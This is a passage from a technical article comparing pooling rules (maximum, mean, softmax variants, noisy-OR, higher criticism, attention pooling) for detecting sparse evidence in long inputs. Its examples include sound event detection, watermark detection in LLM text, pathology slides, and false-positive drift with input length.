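| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Log-sum-exp, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Linear softmax | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Top-3 average | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
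| Rolling mean, $w=3$ | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Noisy-OR | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Linear softmax looks like a good compromise between the maximum and the mean when a document has ten pieces, but with a thousand pieces it is almost the same as the mean. If a designer tunes one of these rules on short documents, it may behave very differently on long ones.

### Which pieces get a training signal

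If only the whole input has a label, the pooling rule also determines what the detector learns. Training compares the pooled score with the label, then adjusts each local score according to its effect on the pooled score, measured by the derivative $\partial S/\partial s_i$.

Wang, Li and Metze (2018) studied this with 17 vehicle and warning sounds in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*. They trained on the 50,000 sound recordings mentioned earlier and tested on 488 others in which annotators had marked when each sound occurred. Each piece was a frame lasting a tenth of a second.

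Under the maximum, only the highest-scoring frame gets a training signal. If a horn sounds three times in a recording, training may reinforce one blast and ignore the other two. The mean gives every frame the same training signal, so training on a recording with a horn also raises the scores of frames without one. The softmax-weighted mean, which the researchers used with $\tau=1$, also gives every frame a training signal, but a weaker one for low-scoring frames.

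Linear softmax has the derivative

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = \frac{2s_i-S}{\sum_j s_j} ,$$

which changes sign at half the pooled score. In a positive recording, frames above that level go up and frames below it go down. If Document A were such a recording, the level would be 0.33, so training would raise the one strong piece and lower the nine others. The property that makes linear softmax odd as a scoring rule is useful in training.

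The measurements agreed with this analysis. The maximum found only 28% of the seconds in which a sound was present. The mean found 48%, but it wrongly marked 3,758 seconds, three times as many as the maximum. Linear softmax had the best F1 score for locating sounds, 43.7 out of 100, compared with 41.3 for the mean and 35.4 for the maximum. For deciding whether a recording contained a sound at all, the mean was slightly ahead, with 50.0 against 49.5 for linear softmax and 45.3 for the maximum.

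Some of these differences shrank with more data. With two million training recordings, linear softmax no longer had the best F1 for locating sounds (45.4, against 46.8 for the mean), though it still produced the fewest total errors. The five rules, one of which used learned weights, performed almost equally well at classifying whole recordings.

Noisy-OR did much worse at locating sounds. In a separate speech experiment by Wang and colleagues, the labels listed the phonemes in each utterance but not their order or timing. The detector trained with noisy-OR had a phoneme error rate of 91.5%, compared with 40.7% for the maximum. For one phoneme, it gave all 130 frames of an utterance a score of about 0.02. Noisy-OR combined these into a pooled score of 0.93, which left training almost nothing to correct, even though the detector hadn't found the phoneme in any frame. Noisy-OR also penalized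 mistakes too heavily, because it counts correlated frames as separate errors. One false alarm that lasted seven frames added 15.5 to the training loss under the maximum, but would have added at least 48 under noisy-OR.

These are small networks from 2018, and the later pathology and factory detectors described earlier did not settle on linear softmax. Zhu and colleagues chose log-sum-exp for medical scans. With every rule except the maximum, training needs all the pieces of an input in memory at once. Pooling a random sample of pieces would save memory but gives a biased result. For Document A with $\tau=0.1$, log-sum-exp over all ten pieces is 0.72. A random sample of five contains the strong piece half the time, and the average result is 0.42. To avoid loading every piece at once, Zhu and colleagues keep a running estimate of the average inside the logarithm for each input and update it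 with a few pieces at a time. They prove that the error of this estimate, averaged over training, shrinks to zero.

### Rare and weak signals

None of these formulas explains which rule is best for a given kind of evidence. Statisticians have an answer for a simplified case.

In the earlier comparison at 1,000 pieces, the maximum and the mean each caught only about a third of the documents in which 30 pieces had a shift of 2 standard deviations. Counting the pieces that score above a threshold works much better. About six of the 1,000 pieces in a harmless document score above 2.52 by chance, compared with about 15 in a positive one. Flagging every document with at least 13 such pieces catches about 74% of the positive documents and fewer than 1% of the harmless ones.

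Counting at 2.52 requires knowing that 2.52 is a good threshold. Higher criticism, the test mentioned in the previous section, avoids this by trying many thresholds. The idea comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would have produced about 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, turned Tukey's comparison into a test that covers all significance levels up to a chosen limit.

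The test first converts each local score into a p-value, the chance that a harmless piece would score at least as high. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots$, and computes

$$HC = \max_i \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(i/n-p_{(i)}\big)}{\sqrt{p_{(i)}(1-p_{(i)})}} .$$

Here $i/n$ is the share of pieces with a p-value of $p_{(i)}$ or less, and $p_{(i)}$ is the share expected by chance. The denominator converts the difference into standard deviations. Because the test uses the largest of many excesses, it requires a larger excess than a count at a level fixed in advance, which offsets part of the gain.

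To see when this is worthwhile, suppose a fraction $n^{-b}$ of the pieces is positive and each positive piece's score is shifted by $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$. Evidence gets rarer as $b$ grows and stronger as $r$ grows. At $r=1$ the shift equals the typical size of the highest harmless score. Yuri Ingster worked out for which values of $b$ and $r$ some test can detect the positive pieces as $n$ grows, and Donoho and Jin showed that higher criticism succeeds for all of those values without needing $b$ or $r$ as inputs.

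If $b$ is below 1/2, more than $\sqrt{n}$ pieces are positive and a sum is enough to detect them, because the standardized mean moves by $n^{1/2-b}\sqrt{2r\ln n}$. This grows without limit even if the signal in each positive piece is very weak. If $b$ is above 1/2, sums fail. Donoho and Jin prove this for Fisher's method, which adds the logarithms of the p-values, at all shifts up to $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

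For this rarer evidence, detection is possible only if $r$ exceeds

$$\rho(b) = \begin{cases} b-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < b \le \tfrac34,\\[2pt] \big(1-\sqrt{1-b}\big)^2, & \tfrac34 < b < 1 .\end{cases}$$

The maximum requires $r > (1-\sqrt{1-b})^2$ throughout, the same condition as in the previous section but in different notation. When $b \ge 3/4$, higher criticism has the same requirement, so the maximum is as good as any rule when positive pieces are this rare. When $b$ is between 1/2 and 3/4, higher criticism detects signals that both the maximum and the sum miss.

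In a document of a million pieces, this middle zone runs from about 32 to 1,000 positive pieces. With 250 positive pieces, the formulas require a shift of about 1.7 for higher criticism and 1.9 for the maximum. With 500, the required shifts fall to about 1.2 and 1.7.

Donoho and Jin simulated a case at the edge of the zone, with 1,000 positive pieces in a million and a shift of 2.04. At a 1% false positive rate, the maximum would catch about 17% of such documents, the mean 39%, and a count of the pieces scoring above 4.07 about 90%. That threshold, twice the shift, is the best one for counting. By chance, 23 pieces would be expected above it, and the positive ones add another 21, an excess of 4.3 standard deviations. Counting above 2.04, where the positive scores are centered, gives an excess of only 3.4 standard deviations, because about 20,900 harmless pieces also score above that level.

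The theory describes the limit as $n$ grows, and convergence to that limit can be very slow. For a slightly weaker signal ($r=0.05$, $b=1/2$), Donoho and Jin calculate that even with ten billion pieces, the expected excess at the best level is 2.3 standard deviations, still below the 2.5 that higher criticism typically reaches by chance. A single p-value that is tiny by chance can also make the higher criticism score enormous, so they recommend ignoring p-values below $1/n$.

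Accurate p-values matter even more. If harmless pieces scored above 4.07 twice as often as the normal distribution predicts, every harmless document would look like a positive one. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, though. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) proves that higher criticism remains optimal for a wide range of distributions. But it requires knowing the distribution of scores for harmless pieces, and for most detectors that distribution is only an estimate.

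### A watermarked passage in a long text

Text watermarks are an exception, which makes them a good test of the theory. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's choice of words. A secret key generates random-looking numbers, which the model uses to choose among plausible next tokens. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the tokens match them better than chance. Human writers don't know the key, so the scores of their tokens follow a known distribution whatever the topic.

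According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Google has put such watermarks in Gemini's consumer products since 2024, and Anthropic stated that every Claude model released after August 2 would embed one. When people paste generated passages into longer documents, the detector has to find a short marked passage among thousands of unmarked tokens.

A common type of watermark divides the vocabulary at each position into "green" and "red" tokens and favors the green ones. If half the vocabulary is green, about 50% of the tokens in human text are green. The usual detector counts the green tokens in the whole text and computes how many standard deviations the count is above 50%. This score is the standardized mean.

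Suppose a 200-token passage in a text of 10,000 tokens carries the watermark, and 75% of its tokens are green instead of the expected 50%. That adds 50 green tokens, which is only 1 standard deviation for the whole text but 7.1 for the passage alone. A window half or twice the length of the passage gives an excess of 5 standard deviations. *WaterSeeker* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves in general that the expected excess, measured in standard deviations, is largest when the window matches the passage exactly.

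They tested this by inserting one watermarked passage of 100 to 400 tokens into Wikipedia texts of 10,000 tokens. The results below are for the green-list watermark in passages written by Llama-2-7b, with 300 marked and 300 unmarked texts.

| Rule | Marked texts missed | False positive rate per text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text sum | 98.3% | 0% | not given |
| Best window of 100 tokens | 38.3% | 0.3% | 1.8 |
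| Best window of 200 tokens | 30.0% | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Best window of 400 tokens | 40.7% | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Best window of any length | 19.3% | 1.7% | 1,632 |
| WaterSeeker | 21.3% | 1.7% | 1.8 |

The whole-text sum had the strictest false positive rate, but even at a looser rate of 1%, it would catch only about 9% of marked texts if the expected excess were 1 standard deviation.

Fixed windows require guessing a passage's length, and they can miss passages when the guess is wrong. Windows of 300 and 400 tokens detected none of the strongly marked passages shorter than 150 tokens. Windows of 100 tokens detected 37.5% of the weakly marked passages longer than 350 tokens, about half as many as WaterSeeker.

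Searching all window lengths avoids having to guess the right one, but takes 27 minutes per text. WaterSeeker, by Pan and colleagues, gets close to the same accuracy in under two seconds. It first averages the scores in windows of 50 tokens to find suspicious regions, then tries different start and end points only in those regions.

A text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million possible windows. If the windows were independent, a target false positive rate of one in a million per window would set off an alarm in every text. But the windows overlap heavily, so the full search flagged at most 1.7% of unmarked texts. A designer can also avoid counting windows. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) divides the text into blocks and compares each block's sum with the distribution of the largest block sum in unmarked text, which already accounts for searching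 many blocks.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the search over all windows, found that this search clearly outperformed the whole-text sum only when 10% of the tokens still carried the watermark. With larger shares, the two performed about equally.

### Watermarks scattered by editing

When someone rewrites a generated text word by word, the marked tokens that survive are scattered. No window contains many of them, so this case is closer to Ingster's setting. The rules to compare are sums and *goodness-of-fit tests*, which measure how far the whole set of p-values departs from chance. Higher criticism is one such test.

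Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) studied the Gumbel-max watermark in *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*. Its local score $Y$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in human text and tends to be higher in watermarked text. One standard detector adds up $-\ln(1-Y)$, the same sum that underlies noisy-OR. Li and colleagues prove that nearly all sums of this kind need more watermarked tokens to survive editing than the best possible test does, while their goodness-of-fit test matches the best possible test.

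The gap between sums and the best test depends on how predictable the text is. If a fraction $n^{-p}$ of the $n$ tokens keeps the watermark and the most likely next token has a probability of $1-n^{-q}$, sums can detect the watermark when $p+q<1/2$, and the best test can when $2p+q<1$. With 10,000 tokens and $q=0.3$, the most likely token has a probability of about 94%. Ignoring constant factors, sums then need about 16% of the tokens to keep the watermark, and the best test needs about 4%. When $q=0$, the two conditions are the same.

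In experiments with a small language model, 400 marked tokens and a 1% false positive rate, sums missed about 60% of very predictable texts, while the best goodness-of-fit test missed about 30%. For less predictable texts, the goodness-of-fit test had no advantage. The researchers also replaced random tokens in generated poems until detection failed. They had to replace 38.9% of the tokens to defeat the best goodness-of-fit test and 38.6% to defeat the best sum.

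*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares eight such tests with the best available sums on unedited text. One of them, the chi-squared test, divides the scores into bins and compares the count in each bin with the count expected by chance. For fairly predictable texts of 400 tokens with the Gumbel-max watermark, it reduced the miss rate from 15.1% with the best sum to 2.9%. For Google's SynthID watermark, the miss rate fell from 44.4% to 10.4%. At 200 tokens, however, six of the eight tests did worse than the best sum on Gumbel-max.

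Much of the gain at 400 tokens comes from repetition rather than rare signals. Predictable text repeats phrases, which produce repeated scores, so the scores no longer follow the distribution expected by chance. When He and colleagues removed the repeated scores, the tests performed about as well as the sums. When they deleted 20% of the words from less predictable text, the best sum missed 6.0% of SynthID texts and the chi-squared test missed 12.6%.

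These tests also ignore the order of the tokens, so they can't distinguish a continuous passage from scattered words. A green-list watermark scores each token only as green or red, so without the order, only the count of green tokens remains. A goodness-of-fit test therefore can't improve on the whole-text sum, which missed 98% of the short passages in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Improving on it requires a rule that uses position, such as a window.

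Even with finer scores, the sum is sometimes the right choice. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, examine a watermark that draws one of $m$ columns of secret random numbers for each token. This design can multiply a token's probability by at most $m$, so no single token provides very strong evidence. They prove that with a fixed number of columns, a plain sum detects the watermark whenever any test can, although its miss rate falls more slowly than the best possible as texts get longer. If the number of columns grows with the text, individual tokens can provide stronger evidence, and the sum again misses some watermarks that other tests can detect.

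Detecting a watermark also doesn't reveal which tokens carry it. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) study rules that judge each token by its own score. They prove that finding even some of the marked tokens, with few false discoveries, requires stronger evidence than detecting that the text contains any. Under some conditions, a test can detect with almost complete certainty that part of a text came from a model, but no rule of this kind can reliably identify even one marked token.

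## Learned pooling: letting training choose the weights

The rules described so far weight each piece by a formula chosen in advance. *Attention pooling* replaces part of that formula with a small neural network that learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each piece. Ilse and colleagues introduced this version in 2018 for multiple-instance learning, and it is now used mainly on pathology slides cut into thousands of patches. Probes on language models can also use it, with tokens in place of patches.

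### From patches to a verdict

Attention pooling handles a slide with $n$ patches in five steps:

1. A feature extractor turns each patch $k$ into a feature vector $h_k$.
2. A two-layer network gives the patch an attention score, $u_k = w^\top \tanh(V h_k)$. The matrix $V$ produces between 64 and 256 numbers in Ilse and colleagues' experiments, the function tanh squeezes each of them to between −1 and 1, and the vector $w$ combines them into one.
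3. The softmax function converts the scores to positive weights that add up to 1: $a_k = e^{u_k} / \sum_j e^{u_j}$.
4. The weighted average $z = \sum_k a_k h_k$ describes the whole slide.
5. A classifier converts $z$ into a probability.

Training adjusts $V$, $w$ and the classifier together, using only the slide's label. Weights that favor tumor patches usually make $z$ easier to classify, so training tends to move toward them.

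In the softmax-weighted mean from the previous section, a single score determines both a piece's weight and what it contributes. Attention pooling sets the two separately, so it can, for example, give a blurred patch almost no weight instead of counting it as healthy tissue.

Ilse and colleagues also proposed a *gated* variant. Since tanh is almost a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, they worried that the scoring network could learn only simple relationships. The gated version adds a second matrix $U$ and a sigmoid function $\sigma$, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

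$$u_k = w^\top\big(\tanh(V h_k)\odot\sigma(U h_k)\big) .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry, so a value near 0 in the second list nearly removes the matching entry in the first.

On 100 colon tissue images, attention pooling reached an AUROC of 0.968, compared with 0.940 for the mean of the feature vectors and 0.918 for their maximum. On 58 breast tissue images of 672 patches each, gated attention and the mean scored almost the same, at 0.799 and 0.796, while the maximum scored only 0.650.

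Later designs are more complex. TransMIL uses a transformer to update each patch's feature vector based on all the others before pooling. CLAM adds a clustering task for individual patches as extra supervision, and ACMIL uses several sets of attention weights and randomly hides the highest-weighted patches during training. Plain gated attention is still widely used. According to *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), it is a standard choice for comparing pathology feature extractors, because differences in the results then reflect the features more than the pooling.

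### What the weights show

Researchers often color each patch by its attention weight and present the resulting heatmap as showing where the evidence is. Ilse and colleagues found that their heatmap of a colon image largely matched the cells experts had marked. But they treat the weights as a proxy for patch labels, and there are several reasons for caution.

A weight has no sign. If the final classifier is linear, with coefficients $c$, the slide's score (apart from a constant) is

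$$c\cdot z = \sum_k a_k\,(c\cdot h_k) ,$$

so a patch contributes its weight times its own evidence, which may be negative. A brightly colored patch may be the main reason the detector called the slide healthy. Ma, Nishikubo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning on H&E Pathology Images Predicts KRAS and TP53 Mutations*, found examples of this in pancreatic cancer. On slides without a *KRAS* mutation, the high-attention areas more often showed well-formed glands.

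The weights also add up to 1 on every slide, so a slide without cancer still has a top-ranked patch. Ilse and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both rescale the weights so that each slide's lowest becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A slide without cancer then gets a bright spot too, and the same color can represent different weights on two slides.

*GCE-MIL* (2026) points out that training optimizes the weights only for classification, but people then reuse them as evidence. One can test whether the detector depends on the highlighted patches by removing them. Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, did this on 1,674 slides of stomach cancer. Removing the patches with the most attention lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.104 on average, while removing the same number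 of random patches lowered it by 0.0006. Removing the top patches had the larger effect on 80% of the slides.

That is good evidence that the weights identify patches the model relies on. It doesn't prove that those patches contain cancer, since a model that had learned to recognize a staining artifact could pass the same test. Ma and colleagues also warn that their heatmaps can't establish a causal link between a tissue's appearance and its mutations.

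Testing the top patches for significance creates a multiple comparisons problem, because they were selected for standing out. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) corrects for this selection. On slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node images, its method found many more significant patches than a Bonferroni correction did.

### Does simple averaging catch up?

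Feature extractors have improved greatly since 2018. Current ones learn from millions of pathology images before anyone trains a pooling rule on their output. If the features already separate tumor from healthy tissue, a learned rule may add little.

Recent comparisons cover several tasks. *Can We Simplify Slide-level Fine-tuning of Pathology Foundation Models?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorted slides into 30 cancer types. *Comprehensive Benchmark Dataset for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer Sections* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,350 lymph node slides into four classes, from no cancer to large metastases. Vanchhay and colleagues separated stomach cancer from normal tissue in 5,036 slides from five Korean hospitals, each time testing on a hospital left out of training. Ma and colleagues predicted *KRAS* mutations, using 353 slides for training and cross-validation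 and 86 from another hospital as an external test.

The values in the table are AUROC, except in the first row, where they are balanced accuracy (the share of each class that the model identifies correctly, averaged over the classes). "Transformer" means TransMIL.

| Task | Maximum | Mean | Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cancer types (Li and colleagues) | 0.746 | 0.849 | 0.791 | not tested |
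| Size of metastasis (Ling and colleagues) | 0.821 | 0.778 | 0.906 | 0.919 |
| Stomach cancer (Vanchhay and colleagues) | 0.843 | not tested | 0.827 | 0.807 |
| *KRAS*, cross-validation (Ma and colleagues) | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.673 | 0.676 |
| *KRAS*, external test (Ma and colleagues) | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.705 | 0.577 |

Averaging can beat attention when the evidence fills much of the slide. A tumor's type affects how much of its tissue looks, and in classifying tumor type the mean beat attention by almost six percentage points. Li and colleagues fed the mean into a two-layer network, but even with a linear classifier it scored 0.830. The results were less clear for HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. On 149 slides, attention scored higher than the mean with a two-layer network but lower than the mean with a linear classifier, for all three feature extractors tested.

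Breast cancer subtypes are an exception to this pattern. In *Histomorphology-Guided Prototypical Multi-Instance Learning for Breast Cancer WSI Classification* (2025), attention had an average AUROC of 0.877 over three datasets, ahead of the transformer at 0.849, the mean at 0.840 and the maximum at 0.834.

The mean remained far behind in the lymph nodes, where a metastasis may occupy only a few patches. Its sensitivity, averaged over the four classes, was 44%, compared with 52% for the maximum, 60% for attention and 62% for the transformer. Better features didn't narrow its gap with attention, which led by 0.099 in AUROC with an older extractor trained on everyday photographs and by 0.128 with UNI, the pathology extractor used for the table. Dilution would explain this, because a better description of each patch doesn't change how small a share of the slide is cancerous.

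Even the learned rules often failed to recognize slides with only isolated tumor cells. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the small number of examples (54 slides) and to the classes differing mainly in the size of the cancerous area. Attention pooling is poorly suited to measuring size because, if all the weight falls on tumor patches, $z$ is the average tumor patch whether the slide contains five of them or 500.

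On stomach cancer, the maximum did best, with a statistically clear lead over attention and the transformer. Vanchhay and colleagues had also built a more elaborate system that pools patches into regions and connects the regions in a graph. That system reached 0.837, while the maximum reached 0.855 when it too combined two patch sizes and subtracted each hospital's average feature vector. The studies differ in features, classes and hospitals, so it is unclear why the maximum beats attention here but loses to it in lymph nodes.

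The *KRAS* differences are too small to show which rule is best. The 95% confidence interval for attention in the external test runs from 0.56 to 0.83. The rules also made different errors at the thresholds chosen for them in cross-validation. The mean had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity (the share of negative slides correctly left unflagged) of 87%. Attention had 54% sensitivity and 77% specificity, and the maximum had 68% and 61%. The transformer had the lowest external AUROC of all nine rules tested, for both *KRAS* and a second gene, *TP53*, and with all three pathology feature extractors.

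Learned weights also need enough labeled slides. In *Exploiting Low-Dimensional Manifold of Features for Few-Shot Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), attention pooling trained on four or eight slides per class distinguished lung cancer types with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.877. On CAMELYON16 it scored 0.455 and 0.492, no better than guessing. With thousands of patches per slide and few labels, many weightings fit the training data, and most of them are unrelated to cancer.

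### Learning from what is missing

A detector can learn a false pattern from the absence of something harmless. If a hospital's technicians put a pen mark on most healthy slides, for example, the detector could learn to call a slide cancerous because it has no pen mark. This violates the standard assumption of multiple-instance learning, that an input is positive only if it contains a positive piece.

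Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial datasets to check whether models satisfy the assumption. They call these datasets algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on software. Each piece is a list of 16 random numbers. Most pieces in every input are background, with numbers centered on 0. Positive inputs also contain one to four positive pieces, whose numbers are either more widely spread than the background's or centered on 1.

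The trap is a "poison" piece, whose numbers are close to −10, making it easy to recognize. By definition, it has no effect on an input's correct label. In the training data, every negative input contains one and no positive input does, so two rules fit perfectly: "positive if it contains a positive piece" and "positive if it contains no poison piece". In the test data, the poison appears in the positive inputs instead. A model that learned the first rule, which is the correct one, is unaffected, while a model that learned the second ranks the inputs backward. A model fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 on the training data and below 0.5 on the test data.

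Four models fell from an AUROC of 1.000 in training to 0.000 in the test: attention pooling, TransMIL, a graph network and MI-Net, an earlier feature-pooling network. Raff and Holt also count a fifth model, based on a Hopfield network, as a failure, but its training AUROC was 0.495. It hadn't learned either rule, so it doesn't meet their criterion for failing. Two neural networks passed with 1.000. One was mi-Net, which scores each piece and takes the maximum, and the other was CausalMIL, which infers a label for each piece.

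Attention pooling can fall into the trap because its weights are always positive, while the classifier's coefficients can be negative. A poison piece with a large weight dominates $z$, and the classifier can treat its features as strong evidence of a negative input. Heatmaps of positive training inputs wouldn't reveal the problem, because those inputs don't contain the poison piece. With a maximum over local scores, an added piece can't lower the result, even if someone adds it to tamper with the input.

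Passing this test doesn't prove that a model is sound, since an older method that deliberately ignores the assumption passed with 0.998. The maximum is also the wrong rule for some tasks. In another of Raff and Holt's tests, an input is positive only if it contains two different kinds of piece, like the beach photo that needs both sand and water. The training data again contained the poison. This time attention pooling scored 1.000, and mi-Net fell from 0.999 in training to 0.000.

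Another test checks whether a model relies on frequency. Positive inputs again need both kinds of piece, but negative inputs contain one or two copies of a single kind during training and 35 to 40 copies during testing. TransMIL scored 1.000, while attention pooling dropped from 0.999 to 0.477. None of the neural networks did well on all three tests.

These results show what the models can learn, but not what they do learn on real slides. A harmless feature that appears in every negative training example and in no positive one should be rare in practice, and models may be less likely to learn weaker shortcuts. Absence can also be real evidence, for instance when a disease destroys a normal structure. The standard assumption is then wrong, and a model that follows it would miss that evidence. The failures matter most in tasks where the assumption is known to hold, such as finding a single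 metastasis.

### When neighboring pieces belong together

Attention pooling, like Raff and Holt's tests, ignores the order of the pieces, so shuffling a slide's patches leaves $z$ unchanged. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) calls this an order-invariant readout. But a tumor usually covers adjacent patches, so several moderately suspicious patches in a row are stronger evidence than the same number scattered over a slide.

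Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025), in *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, measured how much this hurts performance. Each artificial input has 15 to 45 pieces, and each piece has 768 features, only one of which carries information. In negative inputs, that feature is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In positive inputs, it is shifted up by 2 in three adjacent pieces at a random position. Looking at one shifted piece gives a signal of 2 standard deviations, while averaging all three gives about 3.5.

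Because the researchers created the data, they could calculate the best possible detector. It considers every position where the three shifted pieces could start and averages how well each position explains the data. If $x_j$ is the informative feature of piece $j$ and $n$ is the number of pieces, the evidence for a positive input simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i=1}^{n-2} e^{\,2(x_i+x_{i+1}+x_{i+2})-6} .$$

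This formula combines two rules from the previous section. It ranks inputs in the same order as log-mean-exp with $\tau = 1/6$ applied to the rolling means of three neighboring pieces.

The trained models had to learn which feature was informative and that neighboring pieces mattered. With 10,000 training inputs, the maximum, the mean and attention pooling were all at least 0.04 below the best possible AUROC, and more data seemed unlikely to close the gap. TransMIL can take neighbors into account, but it was still at least 0.03 below. Smooth attention pooling, which pulls the feature vectors of neighboring pieces toward each other before weighting them, came within 0.014. It smooths features much as blurring smooths the anomaly maps of factory images.

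TransMIL fell short more because of its training than its design. When Harvey and colleagues set its parameters by hand, it nearly matched the best possible detector, but ordinary training didn't find those parameters. Adding a layer that combines neighboring pieces also improved attention pooling.

Context matters less when each piece is clear by itself. With 400 training inputs and a shift of 4 or more, every method except the mean came close to perfect. With a shift of 1, even smooth attention pooling was about 0.1 below the best possible AUROC. Real datasets are often small. Harvey and colleagues mention that one brain-scan dataset used to test smooth attention pooling has only 1,150 scans for training and evaluation combined.

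### Weights flatten as inputs grow

Learned weights don't prevent dilution. Suppose an attention network gives the suspicious piece in Document A an attention score 5 higher than each of the nine harmless ones. Its weight is then $e^5/(e^5+9)$, or 94%. With 999 harmless pieces and the same score gap, its weight falls to 13%. Averaging the local scores with these weights gives 0.90 in the first case and 0.17 in the second.

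Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this must eventually happen whenever the attention scores stay within fixed limits. Suppose every score lies between $m$ and $M$. The numerator of the softmax is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^m$, so

$$a_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}} \le \frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}} = \frac{e^{M-m}}{n} .$$

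Exchanging $m$ and $M$ in the same argument shows that every weight is at least $e^{-(M-m)}/n$. Every weight therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as $n$ grows, so no single piece can dominate.

The proof applies to the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, with or without the gate. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, a patch's score can't exceed the sum of the absolute values in $w$. That limit may be too high to matter in practice, where the result depends on the score gap that training produces between relevant and irrelevant patches. For example, if $w$ has 128 entries of size 0.1, scores can differ by up to 25.6, enough for one patch to outweigh billions of others.

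How large must that gap be? *Sessa* (2026) proves that the top piece keeps at least a share $1-\delta$ of the weight if its score exceeds all the others by

$$\ln\frac{n-1}{\delta} .$$

To get 90% of the weight, a piece needs a gap of 4.5 with ten pieces, 9.2 with a thousand and 16.1 with a million. The required gap grows slowly, but training on short inputs does little to push the gap beyond what those inputs need. Pathology slides can have from a few hundred patches to tens of thousands. A gap of 8.5 gives one tumor patch 91% of the weight on a slide with 500 patches, but only 20% on a slide with 20,000.

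Veličković and colleagues observed the effect in a small network trained to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of that size, nearly all the weight went to the correct item. As they repeatedly doubled the size, the weights spread out until they were almost equal.

They also measured attention scores in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, as it read about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 5.7 across the model's attention heads, which each compute their own set of weights. With that gap, no token can receive more than about 7% of a head's weight. But some heads had gaps as large as 14.8, which would allow one token to receive almost all of the weight, so different heads flatten at different lengths.

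A lower softmax temperature sharpens the weights, and Veličković and colleagues propose adjusting it while the model runs, which they call an ad hoc fix. A temperature of zero would give all the weight to the piece with the highest attention score. On inputs longer than those in training, that piece is more likely to be the wrong one, in which case the real evidence would get no weight.

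## Setting the threshold when lengths differ

Under nearly every pooling rule, the scores of harmless inputs change with length, so a threshold that works at one length may be badly wrong at another. Flattening attention weights are one example of this problem.

### Drift in opposite directions

Suppose a designer chooses a threshold that flags a share $A_0$ of harmless documents with $n_0$ pieces, then uses it on documents with $n$ pieces. If the rule is the maximum and the pieces are independent, the earlier false-alarm formula gives a new rate of

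$$A(n) = 1-(1-A_0)^{n/n_0} .$$

For the mean, Janga and Zhan derive the corresponding formula in *How Short Is Too Short?*, their 2026 study of detectors of machine-written text. The average score of a human text with $n_0$ tokens varies around a value $\mu_0$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_0/\sqrt{\rho n_0}$. The factor $\rho$, which is at most 1, allows for neighboring tokens that partly repeat each other's information. To flag a share $\alpha$ of human texts, the threshold must lie $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard deviations above $\mu_0$, which is 2.33 for a rate of 1%. In a text of $n$ tokens the standard deviation is $\sigma_0/\sqrt{\rho n}$, so the same threshold lies only $z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}$ standard deviations above the average. The false positive rate becomes

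$$\alpha(n) = 1-\Phi\big(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\big) ,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The factor $\rho$ cancels out. At half the length, 2.33 shrinks to 1.64 and the rate rises from 1% to 5.0%. At a quarter of the length, it shrinks to 1.16 and the rate is 12.2%.

The table shows what happens to a 1% false positive rate under each rule.

| Length compared with the texts used to set the threshold | Maximum | Mean |
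|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.1% | 23% |
| One quarter | 0.25% | 12.2% |
| Half | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| The same | 1% | 1% |
| Double | 2.0% | 0.05% |
| Ten times | 9.6% | practically 0% |

A threshold set on short inputs therefore flags too many long ones under the maximum, and a threshold set on long inputs flags too many short ones under the mean. When the lengths are swapped, each rule produces fewer false alarms than the designer was willing to accept but misses some real cases that a looser threshold would catch.

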